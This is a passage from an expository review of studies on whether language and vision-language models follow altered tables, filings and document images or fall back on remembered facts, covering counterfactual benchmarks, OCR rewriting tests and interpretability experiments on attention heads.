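The *counterfactual gap* is accuracy on the original data minus accuracy on the altered data. For GPT-5.4-Mini it was 0 points for look-up, 10.13 for joins and 18.92 for temporal reasoning. The last two figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because they represent 8 questions out of 79 and 14 out of 74. The table converts the published percentages for six of the ten models into numbers of correct answers, first on the original data and then on the altered data.

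| Model | Look-up (of 61) | Joins (of 79) | Temporal reasoning (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 → 61 | 75 → 70 | 70 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 61 → 61 | 75 → 67 | 57 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 → 59 | 71 → 55 | 49 → 41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59 → 60 | 73 → 57 | 44 → 33 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 56 → 53 | 59 → 34 | 34 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 → 42 | 62 → 28 | 30 → 23 |

The best models followed the altered tables almost perfectly when they had to read only one row. All six models in the table lost correct answers on joins, and the smaller models lost many. The results only partly support Wang and Liu's conclusion that the gap grows from look-up to joins and again from joins to temporal reasoning. The gap grew from look-up to joins for all six models, but five of them lost fewer answers on temporal reasoning than on joins. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose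 gap grew at both steps, and its second increase, about 9 points, is smaller than the 95% margin of error of at least 11.

The choice of edits may explain why joins suffered most. A join question often ends in the kind of fact that Wang and Liu altered, such as the capital of a club's country. Many temporal questions depend on transfer records, which they did not change, so some of those questions may have the same answer in both databases. Some kinds of information are also harder for models to recall. *RelationalFactQA* (2025) reports that models find it much harder to produce a whole table from memory than to recall single cells, even when they can recall the individual facts. A model could easily use a remembered capital to answer a join question, but it is unlikely to remember a full list of a club's transfers in order.

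#### Does the gap prove recall?

Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed between the two databases. They report that in many cases the model began to justify its answer with real-world knowledge instead of the table. This is direct evidence of recall, but they don't say how many explanations they read or what share showed it.

They also didn't test the models without the tables to see which facts each one knew, or check whether the wrong answers matched the original database. They plan to do both. The two versions of a question may not always name the same player or club, because the program that generated them filled in the names separately for each database. If the names differ, some of the gap could come from one version being harder.

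Checking the wrong answers would be particularly informative for questions that combine several facts, because a well-designed question can show at which step the model relied on memory. In an invented example, the question asks for the capital of the country where Liverpool's club is based. The altered tables put the club in Portugal and make Ankara the capital of Portugal and Oslo the capital of England.

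| Club's country | Country's capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the table | Read from the table | Ankara |
| Read from the table | Recalled | Lisbon |
| Recalled | Read from the table | Oslo |
| Recalled | Recalled | London |

Only "Ankara" is correct. A researcher who looked only for the real-world answer would notice "London" but miss "Lisbon" and "Oslo", although both would also come from memory. Other answers, such as "Madrid", would suggest that the model had looked at the wrong row. Because the edits only swap values, "Lisbon" still appears somewhere in the full table of countries, so a model could also pick it by misreading a row. But if "Lisbon" turned up much more often than other wrong capitals, recall would be the more likely cause.

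#### Right answers reached by the wrong steps

A model can reach a correct final answer without following the altered facts along the way. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, tested this with 10,130 questions that link a table, a passage of text and a list of related facts, with one fact altered in each. In one example, the table lists London as the capital of France, and the passage puts London in the United States. The model has to follow the altered facts from one source to the next.

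Fourteen models answered questions that combine several facts and, in response to a separate prompt, gave the chain of facts behind the answer. Every model got the final answer right more often than the chain. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but o3's chains scored 80% and DeepSeek's 65%. In one published example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the wrong item in the middle of the chain and still reached the right answer.

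Memory isn't the only possible explanation for the low scores on chains. Some models may leave out a step that they used, or write it in a form that the scoring doesn't accept. All the tables and passages contain altered facts, so a counterfactual gap can't be calculated. Each question also comes with about 8,300 tokens (words or parts of words) of material, and a model could lose its place. GPT-4.1 mini's final score varied from 69% to 75% with the order of the three sources, although the facts were identical.

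### Altered company filings

A test of financial data gave a much more reassuring result. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, studied how well models extract figures from company reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Because models may have seen these public reports in training, they made a version with false figures.

They took 100 questions about total assets, net income and three financial ratios, replaced the figures and recalculated the answers. They dropped one question because its new figures implied liabilities more than 60 times the company's assets and the models' providers repeatedly returned no response. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, answered the other 99 under five conditions:

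| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| No figures | Declined to answer 100% of the time |
| Altered figures as text | 99.7% correct |
| Altered figures as tagged data | 99.7% correct |
| Altered text, with the original figures as decoys | 99.5% correct |
| Altered tagged data, with the original figures as decoys | 99.5% correct |

The tagged data are in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its meaning, unit and period. The decoys were the company's real figures, relabelled as belonging to an earlier period, another unit or one segment of the business. The decoys added about one error in each format, with 594 answers in each condition.

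These results agree with ContraTable's look-up questions, where the strongest models also followed the altered data almost every time. The ratios show that a model can do a short calculation without relying on memory, provided it is given the figures it needs. But there may have been little conflict between the altered data and the models' memory, because a company's total assets in a particular year are far more obscure than the capital of Portugal. The models declined to answer when they had no figures, as the task allowed, so we don't know whether they remembered the real ones.

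The models also received small packets containing the facts they needed, not full reports. In Du and Tang's main experiment, which used unaltered figures, the same six models averaged 99.5% when given exactly the right facts as text, but 47.2% when given passages that a keyword search had picked from the report. Those passages often lacked a needed figure or lost the layout of a table. Du and Tang never tested the altered figures with keyword search. A model that can't find a number in a long report may be more likely to answer from memory, so 99.7% is probably too optimistic for an agent that has to search whole filings.

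### From text tables to table images

ContraTable, the tests by Chu and colleagues and the altered filings all give the model text. In a comma-separated table, each value has a definite place in its row, and the column names are at the top. In an image, the model has to work out the rows and columns from the layout, which GPT-4V failed to do with HallusionBench's edited medal table.

*MMTABREAL* (2025) gives some idea of how much a table's form matters. It tests models on real tables containing words and pictures, supplied in several forms. Models did best when text replaced the pictures and worst when the pictures were missing. They did slightly worse with the whole table as one image than with text and pictures supplied separately. The tables were not edited, so these differences concern reading alone.

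HallusionBench has only 69 yes-or-no questions about edited table images. A more informative test would turn ContraTable's original and altered tables into images and ask the same 214 questions. The counterfactual gap might well be larger than with text, but that would not necessarily mean that models answered from memory instead of the tables more often.

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of the questions correctly from images of the original tables and 55% from images of the altered ones. When the researchers replace the names of players, clubs and countries with neutral labels, it scores 60%. If the neutral labels don't change how hard the tables are to read, the model can read well enough to answer only about 60% of the questions. Of the 25-point gap between original and altered tables, about 20 points then come from memory supplying correct answers on the original tables, and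 only about 5 from memory overriding something the model could read on the altered ones. Better images or a better encoder might therefore help this model more than a stronger instruction to trust the table.

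## Copying printed text or replacing it with expected text

To answer a question from an image of a table, a model has to find the right cell and copy its text. Even when the page is clear, the model may replace the printed text with expected text.

The expected text can come from language or from facts. English has no word "prbolem", so a model may transcribe it as "problem". If a report names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a model transcribes "Canberra", there was no spelling mistake to correct, so the model has probably drawn on facts about Australia from its training. Both are examples of *rewriting*, which means transcribing the expected wording instead of the characters on the page.

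Almost all the evidence on rewriting concerns spelling, and it may not carry over to facts. A model has two reasons to correct "prbolem" to "problem": the two look alike, and "prbolem" isn't a word. Neither reason applies when "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" in a sentence about Australia, because the names look different and "Sydney" is an ordinary word in that context. A changed digit is an intermediate case, since 1968 looks like 1969 but only knowledge of the first Moon landing could make a model prefer one of them.

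### FaithC4's altered pages

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, July 2026) released FaithC4, the most controlled test of rewriting. (This Amazon team is different from the Lee and colleagues who made CVLAT.) FaithC4 has 1,455 single pages of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The team changed about 5% of the characters on each page and then rendered it in clear 9-point type, so the altered text is fully legible and the correct transcription is known.

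They made three kinds of change, each on separate copies of the pages:

- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- Visual substitution replaces letters with similar-looking ones, as in "stsndord".
- Random substitution replaces every letter, as in "xkpmewqi".

Only words of four or more letters could be scrambled, and numbers were left unchanged. The Chinese pages have no scrambled version because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. On an average English page, scrambling affects about 44 of 599 words.

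The 15 systems include eight general-purpose vision-language models and five that specialise in transcribing documents. The other two, Tesseract and docTR, are traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of text into characters without a large language model. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text on the page and did not mention errors.

#### Two ways to count errors

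Lee and colleagues' main measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words on the page

Suppose a page contains the line "The board disucssed the prbolem at its mnothly meeting yesterday", and a model transcribes it as "The board disucssed the problem at mnotbly meeting yesterday".

1. The line has ten words. The model substituted two ("problem" and "mnotbly") and left out "its", so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.
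2. Three of the ten words were scrambled, and the model restored one of them to its original form. The rewriting rate is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.
3. The model got two scrambled words wrong, and one of those errors was a rewrite. Rewrites therefore make up 50% of its errors on scrambled words.

Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27.4% of altered words, but this figure must be a share of its errors, like the 50% in the example, because the percentages in their table add up to 100% for each system without counting correct transcriptions. Each system rewrites a far smaller share of altered words, which the last column below estimates by multiplying the two columns before it.

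| System | Rise in word error rate (points) | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that were rewrites | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.40 | 1.96% | 53.69% | about 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 3.37% | 23.99% | about 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27.35% | about 0.8% |
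| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.31 | 3.95% | 31.33% | about 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 3.42 | 4.81% | 58.63% | about 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46.37% | about 4.8% |

Even olmOCR-2-7B, which had the highest share of rewrites among its errors, copied more than 95% of the scrambled words exactly. Its rewriting could still do harm. If a 100-page contract had one such typo on each page, we would expect the model to silently correct about three of them.

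Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to the strength of their language priors. Gemini-3-Flash does not fit this explanation well, since it rewrote nothing even though its language model is presumably much stronger than those of the small open systems. The advantage of traditional OCR also depends on the language of the page. Tesseract's word error rate on the unaltered Korean pages was already 40%, and Qwen3-VL-4B did no worse on altered Chinese pages than on the originals.

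#### Errors on the unchanged words

Scrambling a few words also increased errors on the unchanged words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unchanged words rose 7.3-fold, from 0.40% to 2.93%, the largest increase among the general-purpose models. The rate for olmOCR-2-7B rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. The rates for Gemini-3-Flash and docTR each rose by about a fifth.

On an average page, Qwen3-VL-4B got about 16 unchanged words wrong and fewer than two scrambled ones. It rewrote a scrambled word only about once every two pages, so rewriting explains very little of its loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and the errors elsewhere share a cause, because models prone to one tend to be prone to the other. Some of the errors could also come from skipped lines, which would remove scrambled and unchanged words at similar rates.

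### What happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues tested where rewriting starts by highlighting one word on each of 500 English pages and asking Qwen3-VL-4B what it was, then altering the word and asking again. The model gave the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of visually altered ones, but never when random letters replaced it, which left no recognisable word to restore.

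The model's language component processes the image and question through 36 successive layers. Just before the model began to answer, the team compared its internal state for the altered word with its state for the original, at every fourth layer and the last one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The states were nearly identical up to layer 12 (above 0.999) and moved apart from layer 16 onwards. By the last layer, similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random letters.

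Rewriting happened almost entirely where the two states stayed close. Lee and colleagues sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer, and 19 of the 20 rewrites were in the most similar group. That is nearly one in five of the words in that group, whereas the 4.66% rate they report is for all the scrambled words.

They also found that the model gave scrambled words more attention than the originals at some layers, up to 2.14 times as much. They conclude that the model detects the alteration and rewrites the word anyway. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the extra attention is an average over all the scrambled words, and the model rewrote only 20 of them. The similarity result is also less informative than it looks, because a model about to answer "problem" to both versions of a page will be in a similar state just before answering, whatever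 made it choose that answer.

The model rewrote short scrambled words more often than long ones, probably because scrambling a short word changes less of it. It rewrote 18 of 208 words with four to six letters, two of 63 with seven, and none of 138 with eight or more. With only 20 rewrites in total, the decline could easily be more gradual than the sharp cutoff at eight letters that Lee and colleagues describe.

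The highlighted-word task may not represent ordinary transcription well. Qwen3-VL-4B produced exact copies of only 69% of scrambled words when asked about them one at a time, compared with about 96% when it transcribed whole pages.

### Unlikely sentences made of ordinary words

A sentence that names the wrong capital has no misspelled words, so tests that keep words intact are a better guide to how models handle factual edits than tests that scramble letters.

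Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, replaced words on 112 English pages with absurd ones. In one sentence, "published" became "breadboxed" and "issues" became "whispers". They tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses each page into a small number of image tokens before transcribing it. At the strongest compression, the absurd words reduced precision (the share of the output that matched the page) from 88.0% to 76.8%. At the weakest of the three settings tested, precision fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%. The model seems to rely on meaning mainly when it has too little visual detail.

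When DeepSeek-OCR misread an absurd word, it didn't always restore the original. It transcribed "Squeaker", which had replaced "Speaker", as "Square". A test that counted only restored originals would miss this error.

DeepSeek-OCR did much worse on pages of random letters, with a precision of 19.8% at the strongest compression and 61.7% at the weakest. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, still reached 89.5% on them.

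#### Ancient Greek and Arabic

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares five open vision-language models with two traditional systems, Tesseract and Kraken. It tests them on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek, 3,197 scanned lines of Arabic, and newly rendered pages in which either the words or the letters were shuffled. The table shows how much the most severe shuffling raised the character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts characters.

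| What changed | Systems | Greek (points) | Arabic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Vision-language models | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0 to 1.65 |
| Word order | Traditional | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.38 to 0 |
| Letters | Vision-language models | 12.61 to 42.45 | 10.55 to 26.24 |
| Letters | Traditional | 2.79 to 6.05 | 2.53 to 5.65 |

The models copied nonsensical sentences almost as well as normal ones, as long as the words were intact. This suggests that they would usually copy "Sydney" correctly from a clear page that calls it Australia's capital. But unlike shuffled words, that false statement has one obvious correction, and neither study tested text of that kind.

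The large effect of shuffled letters isn't necessarily due to rewriting either. Karamolegkou and colleagues moved letters between words as well as within them, so there was often no original word to restore. They accept that the models may simply be more sensitive to unfamiliar sequences of letters.

On the real scans, Kraken, which was trained on similar books, had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic, at 3.1%, and tied with one vision-language model in Greek, at 4.1%. Tesseract was worse than most of the vision-language models. When the vision-language models got a word wrong, they were more likely than Kraken or Tesseract to produce another real word, an error that is harder for a proofreader to spot. In Arabic, real words made up 44.5% of their substitutions, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract.

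A plausible wrong word does not prove that the model ignored the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each piece of text a model produced:

image gain = log probability with the image − log probability without it

When olmOCR-2-7B got a Greek word wrong, the image made a typical piece of the wrong word only about 1.2 times as likely (median gain 0.17). The model would have favoured that piece anyway, based on the text it had already transcribed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image made a typical piece about seven times as likely (median gain 1.97), which looks more like misreading. The two models can therefore make the same kind of error for different reasons.

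### Legible text and damaged text

If a model fills a gap in a damaged page with text it expects, that counts as a misreading, and the remedy might be a better scan or having the model mark the text as illegible. Lee and colleagues contrast FaithC4 with a 2025 test by He and colleagues, who blur or cover parts of documents and expect models to leave out unreadable characters. FaithC4 doesn't blur or cover any text, so a better scan would not help.

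In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Where a system accepted instructions, they told it to preserve the original spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]".

Vision-language models did best on character error rate, the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a median of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. Qwen's mean was much higher, at 11.17%, because it failed badly on a minority of pages. Some models left out large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves.

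The most worrying errors barely affected these scores:

- On legible text, models corrected some spelling mistakes and left others. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees", but kept "permamentes".
- They replaced people's names and countries with others, in most cases where the print was clearly legible. They also added names to lists.
- Where a patch of the page had no readable text at all, most models wrote plausible words instead of "[ilegible]". Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from their priors.

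Replacing "Peru" with "Cuba" on a page of 2,000 characters would raise the character error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it could change what the document is evidence of. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so we don't know how common they are. The swapped names are the closest example in these studies of models replacing printed text with learned facts. But the original names may not have contradicted anything the models had learned, and the models may simply have produced more likely names.

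Handwriting makes it harder to separate legible text from damaged text. In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) collected 77,572 images of handwriting. For the pages they labelled themselves, mostly students' maths answers, they kept the writers' mistakes in the reference transcriptions. They show Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B correcting such mistakes, but they don't report a separate rate for corrections, and some of the handwriting is ambiguous.

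### Edited facts in document images

Few tests seem to change well-known facts, names, dates or totals in images of invoices, forms, reports or encyclopedia pages. HallusionBench has too few questions about edited images of text to give a reliable rate, and the models received the altered company filings as text rather than as images.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) gives one small example that does involve a fact, a student's solution containing the line "3 + 2 = 6". GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected the sum in one of three transcriptions of the page. After the researchers told it not to correct errors, the problem did not recur. The line contains no unusual characters or words, so the correction must have come from arithmetic or a misread digit. A single page can't show how often this happens.

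Several larger studies come close without testing the same thing:

- *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) finds that vision-language models handle conflicts between supplied information and memory differently depending on the form of the input.
- *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the real names in text documents with fictitious ones and adjusts related details so that the document still makes sense. It even softens phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which might identify the original person. This avoids a conflict with memory instead of creating one.
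- *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) puts the false fact in the prompt. In one example, a receipt shows a total of $50, the prompt says $500, and the model has to calculate a 20% tip. The correct answer is $10, but an error there would come from trusting the prompt and not from memory.
- *FinCriticalED* (2025) checks 9,481 facts on 859 real financial pages. Numbers and units of currency were the most error-prone, but the pages are unedited.

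Models can draw on memory when they answer questions about documents. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) removed all the text from page images and found that older models could still answer some questions about them. Some answers were general knowledge, such as the name of a chemical whose symbol appeared in the question, and others were details memorised from the training documents.

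A proper test could use the same false page for transcription and for questions. For example, if an encyclopedia page names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model could transcribe the page in one session and answer the question "According to this page, what is the capital of Australia?" in another.

| Transcription | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | The model followed the page |
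| Sydney | Canberra | Memory overrode a value the model could read |
| Canberra | Canberra | Memory affected both tasks, or the model misread the page |
| Canberra | Sydney | The model behaves inconsistently |

If models usually transcribed the printed "Sydney" but answered "Canberra", accurate copying would be a poor guide to how they answer questions. Another version of the page with an invented country and city, following MemoReason's approach, would serve the same purpose as CVLAT's anonymized charts. Changed years and totals would be worth testing separately, because the printed and remembered values can differ by a single character.

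### When correction is wanted

Correcting text in images is useful for searching a collection of old letters or proofreading a shop sign, but vision-language models are not especially good at it. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) found that most did better when they transcribed the text before correcting it. In *ReViCo* (2026), another test of this task, one model missed an error on a label even though the containers of black vinegar around it made the right wording clear. A model may therefore fail to correct text when asked to, even if it corrects text that it was asked to copy.

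In a legal, medical or financial record, an error in the original may be the most important thing on the page. A misspelled name in a contract could matter in a dispute about who signed it. If a prescription gives ten times the usual dose, a transcript showing the usual dose would hide the danger from the pharmacist. Such changes are harder to catch when the transcript is fluent, because readers see no sign that they should check the original.

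Some important text, such as a product code, has no expected wording. Lee and colleagues tested models on 150 real product-compliance documents containing ten-character product codes, and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed and wrong codes. Models that read the pages directly had a median score of 68.6%, while systems that transcribed the pages first and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93.5%. The comparison is uneven because the direct models were small and had to find the codes themselves. Still, it shows that a model can do badly on codes even when it has no familiar value to put in their place.

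*Skill2Env* (2026), which creates practice tasks for AI agents, includes a task with an invoice that charges €1,435 instead of €1,425 for five items at €285 each. The agent must keep the printed amount and record the €10 correction separately.

Automatic arithmetic checks can catch such errors, but only if the transcription is accurate. The method in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) accepts invoice data only if the sums agree to within 0.5%. The overcharge is about 0.7% of that line, so a check on the line with that tolerance would flag a correct transcription. If the model silently changed 1,435 to 1,425, the line would pass and the overcharge would be harder to find.

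## How seen and remembered answers compete inside the model

When a model is shown a printed "Sydney" but answers "Canberra", researchers can check whether "Sydney" ever reached the part of the model that chose the answer. They do this with open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Most have used photographs and drawings, such as pictures of a blue strawberry or an animal with an extra leg, rather than charts.

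These findings would carry over to charts only if three conditions held. First, models would have to read a charted value about as reliably as they recognise a colour. That is doubtful, because a colour fills a large area, while a bar has to be matched to both a label and an axis. Second, models would have to recall a country's population in much the same way as the colour of a strawberry, which appears in countless pictures as well as in text. Third, much larger commercial models would have to resolve the conflict between seen and remembered answers in the same way as the models studied, most of which have 3 to 12 billion parameters.

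### Layers, heads and readouts

The language component of a model usually has about 30 to 50 layers. For each token, every layer updates an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one token to another. One head might carry the colour of an image patch to the last token of the question, where the model produces the first word of its answer.

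Researchers use a method called the *logit lens* to estimate the probability of "red" and of "blue" at each layer. It applies the model's final step directly to that layer's state, skipping the remaining layers. The result is approximate because the final step normally works only on the last layer's state. It also shows only what correlates with the answer, so to find the cause, researchers have to change the states or switch off attention heads and see whether the answer changes.

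### Blue strawberries and giant flies

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called Visual CounterFact, which has 575 pictures of recoloured objects and 877 that reverse a familiar size difference, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry. The size pictures are the closest in these studies to the chart with Mars and Jupiter swapped.

Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions about a picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about the world ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table shows their accuracy on the colour questions.

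| Model | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82% | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85% | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 87% | 83% | 85% | 43% |

The models had little trouble describing a blue strawberry. But when asked about the colour of strawberries in general, they often gave the colour in the picture, which is the reverse of memory override.

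Using the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues found that models favour the remembered colour first and switch to the pictured one in the middle to late layers. This pattern fits LLaVA-NeXT better than the other models. When asked about "most" objects, LLaVA-NeXT switched between the two colours at least once on 58% of the recoloured pictures, compared with 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro switched to the remembered colour more often than to the pictured one.

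They then tried to control the answer by subtracting the average state for "most" questions from the average state for "this" questions and adding the difference to the last token's state in several layers. On average, this changed 92.5% of remembered colours and 74.6% of remembered sizes to the pictured ones. Changing pictured answers to remembered ones worked in only about 53% of colour cases and 42% of size cases.

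The intervention shows that the last token's state can determine the model's answer. It is weaker evidence of how the model weighs what it sees against what it remembers, because the added numbers come from the difference between two questions and may only make the model respond as if someone had asked about "this" strawberry.

### A wolf howling at the sun

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) narrowed the search to particular heads in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. They made a dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, from 500 images of absurd scenes. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the image, both models tested strongly favoured "moon".

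The test excluded scenes where a model already gave the odd word a higher probability without the image, which left 436 scenes for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3-12B. With the image, the models gave the remembered word a higher probability than the odd word only about a quarter of the time.

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 attention heads and picked the 20 that most favoured the remembered word and the 20 that most favoured the pictured one. The heads that favoured the pictured word gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for those that favoured the remembered word.

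They then weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text. The share of scenes where the model favoured the remembered answer rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma3. Doing the opposite lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Suppressing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image did not harm accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in photographs, so the models don't seem to need those heads for ordinary recognition.

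This is good evidence that a small group of attention heads can change whether the model gives the seen or the remembered answer. But nobody told the model whether to describe the picture or complete the sentence sensibly. Both "moon" and "sun" are reasonable answers, so the result isn't evidence about errors.

A later study, Kadir and Sonntag's *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), gives a reason for caution about steering experiments in general. They selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, according to how much attention the heads paid to the relevant part of an image. None of the 12 sets steered answers better than random heads from the same layers. But when they blocked heads from attending to the image, some of the selected sets mattered far more than random ones. A head may therefore be able to change an answer even if the model doesn't normally depend on it.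 This doesn't refute Ortu and colleagues' result, because the images in the later study did not contradict anything well known and the push was much stronger. Still, comparing with a single random set is weak protection against this problem, because random sets vary widely.

### Switching off the heads behind remembered answers

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need particular heads. They showed five models recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact and asked what colour each object was "here" and what colour it was "usually". For each model, they kept only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467.

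For each picture, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with one question into the run with the other, and noted which heads shifted the answer. They found 8 to 24 important heads per model, or 1.6% to 3.8% of the total. Setting the output of all these heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers to "usually" questions, but at most 7.5% of the answers to "here" questions.

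Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a few attention heads to bring in memory. Their experiment shows that those heads are necessary for most remembered answers when the question asks for them. The wider claim is less certain, because comparing questions that say "here" with questions that say "usually" will pick out heads that respond to the word "usually".

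They therefore selected heads differently, by keeping the question the same and swapping the recoloured picture for the original. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they switched off each set of heads.

| Model | "Usually" answers, heads found by changing the question | "Here" answers, same heads | "Usually" answers, heads found by changing the image | "Here" answers, same heads |
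|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In three of the five models, the heads found by changing the image mattered more for seen answers than for remembered ones. Seen answers still look harder to disrupt, since intervening on even these heads changed at most 41% of these answers. But in some models, seen answers depend partly on particular heads, which fits poorly with the idea that models can answer from the image without specialized heads.

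The pattern extended beyond colours. On 17 to 33 unusual scenes per model, such as a snowplow clearing sand, switching off the important heads changed 38% to 59% of the remembered answers and 4% to 14% of the seen ones.

Lietzow and colleagues excluded every picture for which a model wrongly gave the usual colour when asked about the colour "here", so their sample contains no cases in which memory overrode the picture. The same heads might be responsible when a model answers "Jupiter" about the edited planet chart, but this experiment can't show that they are.

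### Why models follow memory when they count

Counting gives almost the opposite result. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 generated pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one edited to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. With reasoning mostly turned off, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each image for only a few seconds.

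When models answered incorrectly on edited images, they gave the usual count about 77% of the time. Each question had four options, so random errors would have matched the usual count about a third of the time. The share was nearly as high when models had no options. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones.

Models gave the usual count more often when the edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added parts (22% to 36%). An extra tail is visible evidence against the usual count, but a model that recognises a dog may treat a missing leg as hidden from view.

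It would be misleading to set this result directly against models' habit of calling strawberries blue, because those questions asked about strawberries in general. A fairer comparison uses only questions about the picture:

- Recolouring an object lowered accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points in the three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested.
- Reversing the sizes of two objects lowered it by 4 to 8 points in the same models.
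- Changing the number of parts lowered it by 42 points on average in CounterCount, whose models are newer.

The task therefore seems to explain much of the difference. A model can identify an object's colour from almost any patch of it, but to count legs it has to find each one and keep a total. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which covers several kinds of edit, also found that counting had the largest drop and the most errors that matched expectations. However, its main prompts state the usual expectation, which may encourage such errors.

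The selection of test cases also affects the results. Visual CounterFact uses colours that were unlikely for the object according to LLaVA-NeXT, and it avoids close pairs such as red and orange. Ortu and colleagues removed scenes where a model had no clear expectation to contradict, and Lietzow and colleagues removed pictures that a model got wrong. CounterCount does not filter cases by the models' answers, so it includes those they got wrong.

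Reading a chart could resemble the size comparison or counting, depending on the question. Deciding which of two bubbles is larger is close to the size comparison, on which models did fairly well. Reading a value from a crowded axis takes several steps, as counting does, which gives the model more chances to fill in a remembered value.

### Seen but not used?

Several of these studies conclude that models see the right answer and then fail to use it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, make the fullest case. In this reference's terms, they are arguing that the errors are memory overrides rather than misreadings. The argument needs four premises:

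1. The model's internal states contain the shown value.
2. They contain it even when the model gives the remembered value.
3. The later layers could use the value in the form in which the states contain it.
4. The remembered value displaced it, and the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

There is strong evidence that a model's internal state contains information about the pictured colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the pictured colour from that state. In all ten models, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probes worked well within the first tenth of the layers and almost perfectly by the middle. They worked about equally well whether the model went on to call a blue banana "blue" or "yellow".

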